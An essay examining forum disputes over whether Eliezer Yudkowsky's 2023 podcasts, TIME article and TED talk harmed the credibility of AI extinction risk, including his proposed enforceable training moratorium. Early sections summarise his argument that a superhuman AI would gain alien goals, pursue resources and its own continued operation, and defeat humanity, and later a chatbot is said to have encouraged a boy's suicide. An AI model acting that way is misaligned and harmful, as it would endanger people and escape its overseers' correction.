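# Did Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 media appearances harm the credibility of AI risk? The dispute on LessWrong and the EA Forum

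## The 2023 appearances and the claim in dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist and writer who has argued for many years that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would probably kill everyone. Between February and May 2023 he made that argument to mass audiences on four long podcasts, in TIME magazine and on the main stage of the TED conference. Many people who already worried about AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, disagreed about whether he had helped. Some thought he had finally made the danger a subject for ordinary conversation, while others thought he had made it look ridiculous and that everyone else who took it seriously would suffer as a result. They argued mostly on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and often argued about different things, because a speaker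 can harm "the credibility of AI risk" in several ways.

### Yudkowsky and his argument

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI from doing harm. According to the author's note in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he has worked on the problem since 2001 and many regard him as a founder of the field. In his TED talk, he told the audience that he had more or less founded the field to get the work started early, and that he considered himself to have failed (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He had also appeared on podcasts before 2023. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI* (2018), a conversation that MIRI published, Harris, a neuroscientist with a popular show, introduced him as a much requested guest with "quite the cult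 following".

His argument starts from how engineers build modern AI. They adjust enormous tables of numbers until performance improves, rather than writing the system's behavior line by line, and nobody can read from the numbers why the result works. Yudkowsky expects that companies that keep enlarging such systems will eventually produce one smarter than humanity. Developers steer today's systems by rewarding outputs that people, or other AI systems, approve of. He expects this to fail once a system is smarter than its trainers, leaving it with goals that have nothing to do with human welfare. He declines to predict how it would then defeat us, just as a chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program but can predict that it will win. He thinks people could solve the problem given unlimited time and retries, but that the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to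 try again. In TIME he called the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen" under anything like present conditions. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs (the long computations that produce the most powerful models), and said governments should be willing to enforce it even by an airstrike on a rogue data center.

Forum readers commonly took Yudkowsky's p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe, to be about 99 percent if nothing changes. Their own estimates varied. One EA Forum commenter put the probability below 20 percent and called his plan insane on that basis, and a LessWrong commenter put it at about 1 percent. Both still considered AI a real danger, and one was frightened of it. Disagreement about how well he had performed was therefore hard to separate, from the start, from disagreement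 about how right he was.

### The appearances in order

The series began on 20 February 2023 with *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a 98-minute episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. The hosts had wanted an episode on AI after ChatGPT's release, but the conversation did not go as they had planned. They recorded the introduction shortly afterwards. In it, as transcribed in the LessWrong post *Full Transcript*, one host admits that he is still "dealing with it" and asks the other, half joking, for counseling.

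Five weeks later, news broke of an open letter in which Yudkowsky had no part. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, and *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported it early on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and its page later showed 31,810.

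Yudkowsky answered the letter the same day, in an article that TIME put online at 6:01 p.m. Eastern time on 29 March. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected the signers, but that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The largest of the podcasts, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Fridman, 2023), came out the next day and ran for three hours and 22 minutes. The letter, the article and the interview reached the public within about two days of each other, so any of them could have been the reason someone changed their mind about AI at the end of March 2023. The interview also required patience from listeners. According to the outline on the podcast's page, it opens with GPT-4 and the question of publishing its code, and the part on how AI might kill people starts an hour and 35 minutes in.

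The longest interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky — Why AI will kill us* (2023), followed on 6 April and ran just over four hours. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, spent much of it proposing reasons why AI might not be fatal. He directed listeners short of time to about seventy minutes near the end, where the two debated those reasons one by one.

The TED talk took place in Vancouver on Tuesday 18 April, a date that a commenter in the LessWrong thread *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* worked out from the conference programme and Yudkowsky's Twitter posts. The date is consistent with *TED, AI, and the test of time* (Marcus, 2024). Marcus spoke in the same session, as did Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. MediaPost reports that Chris Anderson, who runs TED, told the audience he had invited Yudkowsky only days before, to bring a more urgent voice into the discussion.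 Yudkowsky said that he had heard on the Friday before, and that he had six minutes and no slides. The audience had mixed feelings about AI anyway. According to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023), most raised their hands that Tuesday when asked whether AI excited them, and most raised them again when asked whether it scared them.

EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), a 77-minute conversation with the host Russ Roberts, appeared on 8 May. TED did not release Yudkowsky's talk, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), until 11 July. An account belonging to a TEDx group in India (TEDx events are local ones that use the TED name) had already posted a recording and then taken it down. Many of the comments on LessWrong concern this earlier upload, and several readers mistook the talk for a minor TEDx one.

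The size of the audience is harder to establish than the dates. The summary page Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) lists 1.8 million YouTube views for the Fridman interview, and a saved copy of the YouTube page for Bankless (2023) shows 294,537. Neither count has a capture date, though views accumulate for years, and neither includes people who listened through a podcast app. The counts support little more than a guess that Fridman's audience was several times larger. There is even less evidence for the TIME article's readership. An EA Forum commenter cited a print readership of 1.6 million for the magazine, but that figure does not measure how many people read one opinion piece online, and another reader of the same thread was unsure whether the piece had appeared in print.

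### Where the argument took place

The users of LessWrong and the EA Forum are not representative of the public Yudkowsky was addressing. LessWrong is a discussion site that grew out of his writing on rationality and AI. Its regular readers knew his vocabulary and reasoning long before he appeared on Bankless, and a number of them became interested in the subject because of him. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them rank AI risk among the most important problems.

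Readers on both sites can vote separately on whether a comment deserves attention (karma) and whether it is right (agreement). The two scores usually move together. In the EA Forum thread on the TIME article, Wil Perkins objected strongly to showing the piece to people outside the movement, since it might turn newcomers against effective altruism. The comment's karma fell to minus eight. Vasco Grilo, who had upvoted the comment despite disagreeing with it, replied with some puzzlement, and another reader pointed out that its karma was higher than one would expect given how many people disagreed. An outsider therefore cannot tell from low karma alone whether readers found a comment unhelpful or simply thought it wrong.

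Most of the material comes from a handful of threads:

- The EA Forum thread on the TIME article, with 75 comments, turned on whether the piece would alienate newcomers and whether its terms of enforcement were reckless.
- In the LessWrong thread on the same article, one reader saw a recent shift in the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without being dismissed as absurd, while another would support a halt only in return for far more spending on life extension and on raising human intelligence.
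- A separate post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the TIME article, dated 5 April, stands at 217 points and 86 comments in LessWrong's *Public Reactions to AI*.
- In the LessWrong thread on the Fridman interview, listeners went over where the two men had lost each other, and one expected it to bring in more new users than Bankless or TIME.
- The thread on the Patel interview has one reader delighted by the "media blitz" and another who wished Yudkowsky had spent the hours on a paper that critics could cite and attack.
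- "Catching the Eye of Sauron", a LessWrong post named after the all-seeing enemy in *The Lord of the Rings*, holds that anyone who seeks the attention of the whole world should either plan for it properly or stay out of sight; its author disowned parts of the post in July 2023 but kept to that dilemma.
- *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, also on LessWrong, treats public frights about AI as openings for persuasion, and warns that forceful argument could waste them by causing polarization, the hardening of opinion into opposed camps that stop responding to each other's arguments.

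The critics in these threads were rarely hostile to Yudkowsky. In *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the commenter who judged the talk most harshly also says he is the reason they are in the field and considers him one of the smartest people alive.

### What the claim could mean

In this dispute, credibility means an audience's willingness to treat a person or an idea as worth hearing out. It differs from persuasion, because a listener can reject Yudkowsky's conclusion and still think AI risk is a respectable thing to worry about. In that case, he has failed to persuade the listener but has not harmed the credibility of AI risk. The claim that he did harm leaves open whose credibility suffered, with whom, and compared with what.

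The loss of credibility could fall on Yudkowsky, on other people who campaign about AI risk, or on the idea itself. On the EA Forum, a critic of the TIME article feared that "we lose credibility", meaning everyone working on the problem, and that it would become harder to cooperate with sympathetic people who still wanted to use AI. Another commenter there thought Yudkowsky could lose standing without harming the others' credibility, because the people worried about AI had become so numerous and varied, including public figures as different as the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A LessWrong user complained that acquaintances had become irritated with "the whole topic". Each kind of loss needs different evidence. Mockery of Yudkowsky under a video is evidence about his own reputation, but only weak evidence that an official has stopped listening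 to more moderate researchers or that a viewer now thinks extinction less likely.

Whether the appearances harmed credibility depends partly on the audience. "AI scares and changing public beliefs" reports that laypeople are surprisingly easy to convince and machine learning researchers surprisingly hard, and considers the researchers more important because the public takes its cues from them. It describes a friend who had worked at the AI company DeepMind, thought dangerous AI was thirty years away, if it came at all, and saw the people who talked of extinction as something like a cult. How much it matters to lose credibility with such researchers depends on the strategy. An EA Forum commenter distinguished staying friendly with the AI companies while speeding up safety research from getting governments to slow the companies down. Angering developers is a serious setback for the first strategy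 and an expected consequence of the second. Government officials are another audience, and a reporter did raise the TIME article at a White House briefing. Potential recruits are also an audience. "Catching the Eye of Sauron" is concerned with the few thousand gifted young people who might become safety researchers, and a broadcast could put off most of its listeners and still reach some of them.

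Any claim that the appearances did harm depends on what would have happened if they had not taken place, or if someone else had made them. One LessWrong commenter gave the Fridman interview four out of ten and thought that other advocates, such as Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, would have earned at least an eight. Another commenter in the same thread expected a "shitshow" and thought even that was probably better than nothing. Both can be right, because the first compares Yudkowsky with a better speaker and the second compares him with silence. EconTalk offers something close to a real comparison of speakers. Roberts had been skeptical about AI risk, and *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes him as more or less won over in an episode with the writer Erik Hoel, who made the case for extinction risk gently. At TED, there seems to have been no alternative speaker.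 Anderson created the slot days beforehand to add urgency, and if Yudkowsky had declined, the session might have gone ahead without anyone predicting human extinction. Silence is also an awkward baseline, because even if Yudkowsky had refused every invitation that spring, the pause letter, which Elon Musk signed, would still have been in the news.

Whether an interview harmed an idea's credibility depends on what it is compared with and how much each listener's opinion matters. Suppose a million people hear an interview about a danger they have never considered. Afterwards, 50,000 think it deserves attention and 20,000 have decided that only cranks believe in it. A better speaker would have won over 100,000 and lost 5,000. The interview gained the idea a net 30,000 people compared with no interview, but a better speaker would have gained it 95,000. Now suppose the 20,000 include so many engineers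 and officials that each person lost matters as much as three people gained. The interview would then be a net loss equivalent to 10,000 people.

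## The objection to his manner: jargon, certainty and dress

Many critics of the 2023 appearances accepted much of what Yudkowsky said but objected to how he said it. Their argument has three premises: he assumed knowledge that his listeners lacked, he sounded certain and impatient, and newcomers to a subject judge a message largely by the person delivering it. They concluded that he repelled listeners, some of whom came to dislike the subject as well as the speaker. Some evidence supports each premise, but the conclusion needs more, because a listener can find him obscure and arrogant and still come away worried about AI.

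In "Catching the Eye of Sauron" (7 April 2023), the LessWrong user Casey_ complained that Yudkowsky had sought the whole world's attention and was still spending hours arguing with strangers on Twitter. The post also describes how Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, chose whom to engage with. He avoided discussion with people who shared Yudkowsky's views, comparing it to debating creationists, but he would talk to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who also warns about AI. But Russell has academic standing that Yudkowsky lacks and makes less drastic claims, so LeCun's preference may have had little to do with Yudkowsky's manner.

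### Missing steps and missing notes

Most of the complaints about assumed knowledge concern the Fridman interview. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine himself in a box, thinking much faster than the aliens outside it. The exercise makes a large gap in intelligence concrete, because a listener who works out what he would do in the box gets some idea of what an AI might do to the people who built it. Fridman kept drifting off the subject, and Yudkowsky repeatedly brought him back to it. In the LessWrong thread on the interview, one listener found the exchange painful and thought they could have finished the exercise if Yudkowsky had offered Fridman a few answers to choose from. Another thought Yudkowsky should have given up on it sooner, since people who don't get a point are often just bored and see no reason to try.

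Another commenter in the thread thought Yudkowsky's argument had a gap because he had not explained convergent instrumental goals well enough for Fridman's audience. AI safety researchers use this term for goals that help with almost any other goal, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. An AI has a reason to pursue these whatever else it is trying to do, so it can come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile purpose. Without that explanation, listeners tend to assume that an AI would have to change in some strange way before it turned on us, which is harder to picture and sounds easier to prevent.

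The box thought experiment did reach some newcomers. A new LessWrong user praised it as a way to imagine a much greater intelligence, but objected that it assumes, without saying so, that AI will be alien. Since engineers train these systems on human writing, the user suggested, a fast human among slow humans might be a better comparison. Another new user asked why a mind with no fixed lifespan would be impatient with slow ones. Both understood the thought experiment well enough to argue with it and were still interested. But the reactions of people who register on a specialist site after a three-hour interview are weak evidence of how it affected those who switched it off.

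The EconTalk interview in May drew harsher criticism. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the discussion site The Motte, a listener who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky called the conversation a train wreck. Roberts opened with an easy question, why AIs would kill everyone. Yudkowsky responded by asking Roberts to explain why they wouldn't, so that he could look for holes in the explanation, and this pattern continued. The listener thought this missed the purpose of the interview, which was to reach Roberts's large audience rather than to correct Roberts. They suggested that Yudkowsky prepare a five-minute explanation without jargon and test it on people who had never heard of him. They thought the Patel interview was much better, mostly because Patel knew more and asked better questions.

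Yudkowsky seems to have used more than one interview to look for errors in the other person's reasoning. The LessWrong thread *Linkpost for Accursed Farms Discussion Debate with AI Expert* concerns another YouTube interview from 2023, in which he spent most of the two hours questioning the host's intuition that AI isn't really intelligent. The person who started the thread guessed that he had agreed to the interview to learn how to talk to a different audience. One commenter advised him to interrupt less and show less exasperation, and suspected that he was trying to "debug" the interviewer's thinking on air. Another found the host so rambling that Yudkowsky seemed patient by comparison. Close questioning suits a host who has thought hard about the subject, but otherwise the audience spends much of the time listening to the host's confusion.

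Jargon can't explain all of the resistance. In *EconTalk podcast Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*, a LessWrong thread on the Roberts interview, a commenter looked through the reactions of the show's usual audience and found them "mixed at best". Many of those listeners seemed not to have read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, but the ones who said they had did not accept his specific arguments either. Plainer speech would have helped listeners who couldn't follow him much more than those who understood him and disagreed.

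Hoel had apparently persuaded Roberts earlier that spring, but the listener on The Motte thought Roberts was unconvinced at the end of his hour with Yudkowsky. Hoel's manner may have worked better. Or Roberts may have accepted that AI is dangerous but not that it will kill everyone, which is the harder claim and the one Yudkowsky was defending.

Other critics blamed a lack of preparation. Under "Catching the Eye of Sauron", the commenter who gave the Fridman interview four out of ten asked why Yudkowsky hadn't brought notes with stories, analogies, or quotations from respected researchers admitting that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The commenter estimated that the public had given him about six million hours of attention. A defender replied that Yudkowsky came across as genuine in a way that other spokespeople don't, and pointed to friendlier comments on Reddit. Yudkowsky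 described the Bankless episode as unscripted and unrehearsed, and gave this as a reason not to judge his ideas by it. The lack of rehearsal also supports the critics' complaint.

Listeners who looked for the missing steps afterwards had trouble finding them. Another commenter under Casey_'s post said that people had come away from the podcast concerned but unconvinced, and asked for a single document that set out every step and that Yudkowsky would accept as a fair target for criticism. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann had written a paper called "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", and one of them replied that it was the nearest thing. A reader found it well written but thought it covered the most important part too quickly, which was how an AI would get control of factories that make weapons. Somebody answered that no one can list the steps a smarter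 mind would take. That answer won't satisfy a newcomer who wants to know how it would happen, however well a speaker delivers it.

### The Ezra Klein interview

In 2025, after Yudkowsky published a book on AI risk, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed him. LessWrong readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had improved. One called it nearly the ideal Yudkowsky interview for outsiders, because Klein was skeptical but sympathetic, covered the important points and didn't let the conversation get stuck on any one. Another, who was partway through the interview, was impressed and thought media preparation had helped.

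A third reader agreed that Yudkowsky had done better than in similar appearances but thought the interview went wrong about halfway through, when Klein suggested that companies can already make their systems behave roughly as we want and could correct the remaining faults as they go. Yudkowsky seemed to this reader too disdainful of the idea to engage with it. Another listener complained that he answered questions with analogies that had no obvious connection to them, and said that a friend who was a fan of Klein's had got lost.

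One of the analogies that caused trouble was Yudkowsky's use of evolution to argue that training an AI toward a goal need not give it that goal. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, but humans don't consciously try to leave as many as possible. A reader who found the comparison persuasive thought that most people don't feel its force because they rarely use evolution to make sense of anything. The inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between their existing beliefs and his conclusion, was too great. Yudkowsky also mentioned a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, to show that nobody had programmed it to do so. A LessWrong reader remarked that most people telling the story would at least have said that the boy died.

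Another reader thought that he does best in long interviews, where he can fit his analogies to the host and ask them to play the escaped AI. This fits the praise for the Patel interview, which was long and had a well-informed host. But listeners complained that he assumed too much in the Fridman interview, which ran more than three hours, and many were lost in the Klein interview even though Klein knew the subject well. The reactions are consistent with a modest improvement, though the readers were relying on memory to compare interviews with different hosts and formats.

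### Certainty and polarization

"AI scares and changing public beliefs" argues that a speaker who sounds too sure of himself may do more lasting damage than one who is hard to follow. Its author, who had done academic research on cognitive biases, says polarization starts when listeners feel that a speaker looks down on them. They then want to find reasons why the speaker is wrong, so they notice and remember the evidence that suits them, and their friends reward them for agreeing.

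The author's main example is climate change. As the evidence and expert opinion converged, about half of the public became more skeptical that humans were responsible. The author does not attribute this to the backfire effect, in which evidence strengthens the belief it contradicts, because that effect seems to occur only in some situations. Facts and arguments can therefore still work, provided the audience likes and trusts the speaker and has time to think. AI risk also had an advantage in 2023, because most people had no firm opinion about it and it was not yet a partisan issue.

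Yudkowsky's certainty worried the author for two reasons. It implies that anyone who disagrees is a fool, and it makes him easy to dismiss on the grounds that nobody could really be that sure. He might be right to put the chance of doom at 99 percent under certain assumptions, but few people will wait for him to explain them.

A commenter on the post found the same fault in Yudkowsky's use of the word "obvious". He had tweeted ten "obvious" reasons why advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, the first being that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity. The commenter liked the list but took "obvious" as a hint that everyone who disagreed was a moron. Another reader thought this unfair, because Yudkowsky hadn't said that, and if calling the reasons against a view obvious insults everyone who holds it, it is hard to see how anyone could argue against the view at all. The commenter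 replied that the word was typical of Yudkowsky's attitude, which friends outside the movement found insufferable.

One adjective in a tweet is slight evidence of contempt, but Yudkowsky also used the word "obvious" in TIME about the death of everyone on Earth. Readers new to the argument will not find that outcome obvious, and calling it obvious doesn't help them see why he expects it.

The comparison with climate change is weaker than it looks. As one commenter pointed out, fossil fuel companies paid for efforts to confuse the public, so some of the skepticism would have appeared however politely the scientists had spoken. Another commenter, who had followed a blog that criticized reconstructions of past climates, remembered researchers who wouldn't admit mistakes for fear of helping the other side. If that was why they lost trust, the lesson for people warning about AI is to admit mistakes,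 which a gentle speaker can fail to do as easily as a harsh one.

Under Casey_'s post, one commenter called trying to avoid polarization a fool's game, since a polarized issue at least wins over half of the population, and events might win over the rest. Another replied that half would be dangerously few, enough to make researchers feel important but not enough to pass the policies they needed. A third commenter, who had written a post on polarization the day before, made a similar point about experts. If half of them were persuaded and the rest hardened their opposition out of irritation, policy would be as gridlocked as it is on climate. This commenter wanted Yudkowsky to improve quickly or step aside as the public face of the cause, but did not know whether he could pass his invitations on to anyone else.

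### Experts and the reply to Quintin Pope

The best-documented example of Yudkowsky's alleged impatience is on LessWrong. On 21 March 2023 Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), criticised the Bankless interview in a post titled "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'", which LessWrong listed as a 39-minute read. Yudkowsky commented that it was "kinda long" and asked which part was the strongest, so that he could test whether it held up. He also wondered why Pope had answered a simplified podcast when more detailed arguments were available.

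One reader called this response enraging, because Yudkowsky's supporters often complain that critics don't engage with his ideas, and this critic had. A MIRI donor who had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky for years was "insanely disappointed" and now thought doom slightly less likely. Readers rarely reported that his manner had changed their view of the risk itself, and the donor's change had nothing to do with Yudkowsky's performance on the podcast.

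Other readers defended Yudkowsky. They said that he had already debated critics such as Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah at length, that nobody can answer every serious criticism, and that asking Pope for his best point was better than ignoring the post. Pope responded to the request with a passage on whether current AI improves itself. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misunderstood him, and that he had meant only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope said this reading had never occurred to him, thanked Yudkowsky, and added the clarification to the post with an explanation of why he still disagreed.

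Yudkowsky then suggested that a critic who wanted to engage with his ideas should pick an item from "A List of Lethalities", his 2022 summary of the reasons he expects AI to kill everyone. Pope had done so seven months earlier, in a post on the evolution analogy. That post had drawn less than a twentieth of the comments that Pope's reply to the podcast attracted in a day, so critics who want readers will naturally answer the podcast.

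A longer comment attributed the irritation to a difference in purpose. Pope was addressing the same Bankless audience that Yudkowsky had addressed, and did not need a personal reply. By replying only that the post was long, Yudkowsky risked looking lazy to people he had worked to win over. The commenter thought silence would have been wiser.

All this shows how a LessWrong audience reacted to a brusque reply, not how machine learning researchers react to an interview. The best evidence on researchers is anecdotal and comes from "AI scares and changing public beliefs". Its author admits to becoming forceful with skeptical experts and getting terrible results. A first serious talk with the friend who had worked at DeepMind went almost as badly as expected. In a second, the author listened and argued gently, and the two found that they mainly disagreed about how soon dangerous AI would arrive.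 The gentler talk clarified their disagreement but did not resolve it, so even a very tactful Yudkowsky might have persuaded few such people in 2023.

### The fedora and the steampunk outfit

Commenters on "Catching the Eye of Sauron" argued about Yudkowsky's fedora, a hat that many people online associate with resentful young men. One rejected advice that he give it up, arguing that telling people to dress down was fake and gave too much weight to the tastes of the internet over those of officials, AI researchers and ordinary Americans. The same commenter suggested that he might even have worn the hat to show that he didn't care what mockers thought. Another would have liked a world in which a fedora is just a hat, but thought preventing extinction was more important and told him to "lose your pride and ditch the fedora".

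By the end, the critic and the defender disagreed less. The critic conceded that most regular people probably don't care about the hat, but maintained that a media-savvy guest would still think about clothes before an interview. The defender withdrew the theory about mockers after finding Yudkowsky's own explanation on Twitter. Yudkowsky said he wore the fedora because he liked how it looked, and that he was open to suggestions for other hats.

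The objection returned in a sharper form three years later. On 5 May 2026 the podcast Doom Debates announced a debate between Yudkowsky and an anonymous "AI lab director", who had paid $10,000 for it. The opponent shouted, swore and interrupted. Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit, a style that mixes Victorian dress with imaginary machinery. Three days later Oliver Kuperman posted *Please Be Serious* on LessWrong, asking him to keep writing but to stop making public appearances.

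Kuperman believes that AI threatens human existence and credits Yudkowsky with much of the field's development, but says each of his appearances hurts the cause. Kuperman argues that well-known people choose their opponents carefully to protect their reputations. Someone with impressive credentials and great charm might get away with strange clothes and a shouting match, Kuperman argues, but Yudkowsky did not finish high school and is not, in Kuperman's view, a charismatic speaker. Kuperman also cites a Reddit poll in which a narrow majority said they would not take Yudkowsky seriously.

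Kuperman attributes Yudkowsky's indifference to fatalism, the idea that his reputation hardly matters if humanity is probably doomed. The remark that the post quotes doesn't quite support this. In it, Yudkowsky says he might change his ways, or more likely withdraw from public view, if it ever looked like "the difference between death and life". He seems to doubt that his clothes make much difference. That is a factual question, and Kuperman could be right about it.

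*Please Be Serious* was unpopular. It had a score of minus eleven and fifteen comments on LessWrong, and a copy on the EA Forum drew no comments. One reader objected on principle, because they thought it authoritarian to tell people how to dress. Another accepted that ordinary clothes would help Yudkowsky's reputation a little, and would have wanted them for a meeting with the president, but saw no harm in some fun at an unimportant debate with 17,000 views. Kuperman replied that the video was public and that anyone could use it to make Yudkowsky look like an unqualified grifter.

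Another reader disputed the description of Yudkowsky. This reader argued that founding an AI nonprofit and writing a well-known book are rarer achievements than a college degree, and that nobody else was clearly better at explaining a difficult case. Kuperman proposed Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. The reader would also have bet that a poll would place Yudkowsky in the top tenth of the population as a speaker, while Kuperman thought that even Yudkowsky would not call himself the most charismatic speaker.

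One commenter, who professed no love for Yudkowsky, defended him by comparing him with Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free software movement and is known for his eccentricity. The commenter said that respectable intellectuals spoke publicly for that movement at the same time as Stallman. They could win over people who trust someone in a business suit, while Stallman attracted unusual people who then worked unusually hard for the cause. The commenter thought Yudkowsky might do the same for AI risk, but expected most people to consider him a worse representative than Stallman. Kuperman answered that most of the public still knows little about AI safety, and that it makes more sense to address them than to try to attract steampunk enthusiasts.

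The comparison works only if there are enough respectable speakers for the public to notice them. There were many in 2026, and the commenter could point out that even billionaires were talking about the danger. A viewer who first heard about AI risk on a podcast in February 2023 had fewer speakers to compare Yudkowsky with.

Nobody in these exchanges could show how much clothes matter. One reader suspected that people are tired of polished professionals and might trust someone who looks less rehearsed, but admitted having no proof. Kuperman, who comes from Florida, thought people there would find the steampunk outfit distracting. Someone who heard only the audio of the 2026 debate thought it was the opponent, not Yudkowsky, who had never meant to have a serious conversation.

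## The objection to what he asked for: the TIME article

Readers on the forums disagreed about the plan Yudkowsky proposed in the TIME article and about whether he should have put it in front of a mass audience. Their complaints had little to do with jargon or clothes. The EA Forum user justsaying called the plan insane but praised Yudkowsky for stating it honestly, and a LessWrong reader thought the article was his writing at its best.

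### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions, even for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. He was tempted to exempt systems built only for biology and biotechnology, if they weren't trained on text from the internet, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. Countries would sign agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold.

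Most of the objections were to what he wrote about enforcement. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should state explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

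He did not expect governments to do any of this. In notes on Twitter two days later, he called the plan a last resort that humanity probably didn't have, and said he expected everyone to die. But he wrote that if enough people woke up one day and decided they wanted to live, a coalition of nuclear powers could carry out the plan.

Some readers thought the policy was wrong, and would have thought so even if he had proposed it in a private memo. Others feared that proposing it in TIME would damage the credibility of everyone else working on AI risk, even if the policy was right. The same people often made both complaints, and the disagreement over policy is much of the reason the debate was so heated.

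That dispute was largely about probabilities. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that even a 15 percent risk of extinction from AI should frighten us far more than nuclear war. A user called justsaying, who put the risk below 20 percent, asked him how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove. Nobody replied with figures, though whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on them. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 15 percent might accept a policy that cut it by five percentage points and raised the risk of nuclear war by two. The policy would look much worse if it cut the risk of extinction by two points and raised the risk of nuclear war by five, however high the risk from AI. Another user, RobertM, pointed out that countries already accept small increases in nuclear risk for other ends,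 and gave Western aid to Ukraine as a possible example.

### Treaty enforcement or preemptive war

How much a proposal harms its supporters' credibility depends partly on how far it goes beyond what governments already do. In the EA Forum thread on Yudkowsky's article, David Mathers thought the proposal went much too far. He saw a very prominent member of the community asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. He took this as a reason to heed warnings about naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing crazy-sounding things because a quick calculation favors them. Daniel_Eth added, for those who hadn't read the article, that Yudkowsky wanted a policy of striking in certain circumstances and was not calling for any particular strike now. Mathers edited his comment to make this clear.

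Bensinger thought the policy made sense and described it as an international treaty "with teeth". Mathers replied that the phrase hid what Yudkowsky had actually proposed. Treaties bind the countries that sign them, but Yudkowsky was willing to attack countries that hadn't.

Daniel_Eth doubted that this made the proposal so unusual. If a country stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly built biological weapons, he would expect the treaty's members to respond, possibly by force. He expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and thought that if the major powers had agreed on a ban, smaller countries might simply shut their data centers down. Bensinger agreed. Many people in effective altruism already believed that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he thought Yudkowsky had only been frank about what treating it that way would mean.

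JWS cited two Israeli airstrikes as precedents, one on an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and the other on a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007. Neither had led to a war. Jason objected that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia.

Yudkowsky conceded more to Mathers than his defenders did. In his Twitter notes he accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories and called an alliance that threatens to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary", though he too cited the Iraqi reactor. Readers who presented the plan as ordinary treaty enforcement therefore made it sound more normal than he thought it was.

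On LessWrong, readers of Yudkowsky's article argued over whether it was a "call for violence". One said it wasn't, because treaties with clear terms and known penalties usually make wars less likely. Another said it absolutely was, and compared it to a mugger's demand for money. A third called it a conditional call for violence, but thought people normally reserve the phrase "call for violence" for something more exceptional than the usual tools of foreign policy. Someone else replied that urging the 2003 invasion of Iraq was also a call for violence, even though many mainstream people did it.

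They agreed on most of the facts and disagreed mainly about whether to label his proposal a call for violence. The label matters a good deal for credibility, because a person who hears only that Yudkowsky called for violence will not picture a treaty, and may not read the article to find out what he proposed.

### The cost to other people

jacquesthibs, who had posted the article to the EA Forum, feared that "we lose credibility" and the cooperation of sympathetic people who wanted to use AI. jacquesthibs did not think the article's proposal would work, and expected its failure to discredit other people worried about AI. jacquesthibs was less convinced of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the leading AI companies, and suspected that a campaign to speed up alignment research would spread better than a demand for a long ban.

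This argument is weakest where it assumes that a failed demand discredits the people who made it. Campaigners often ask for things they don't get. A failed demand hurts them only if listeners think it was foolish to make, and it hurts their more moderate colleagues only if listeners treat them all as one group. ThomasW, another commenter in the thread, thought listeners were unlikely to do that now that so many different people were warning about AI.

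The user lilly, whose friends and family had recently begun to worry about AI, also doubted that the article would alienate people. On Twitter, lilly and jacquesthibs each found reactions that matched their own expectations, and lilly then showed the article to four friends to see how they reacted.

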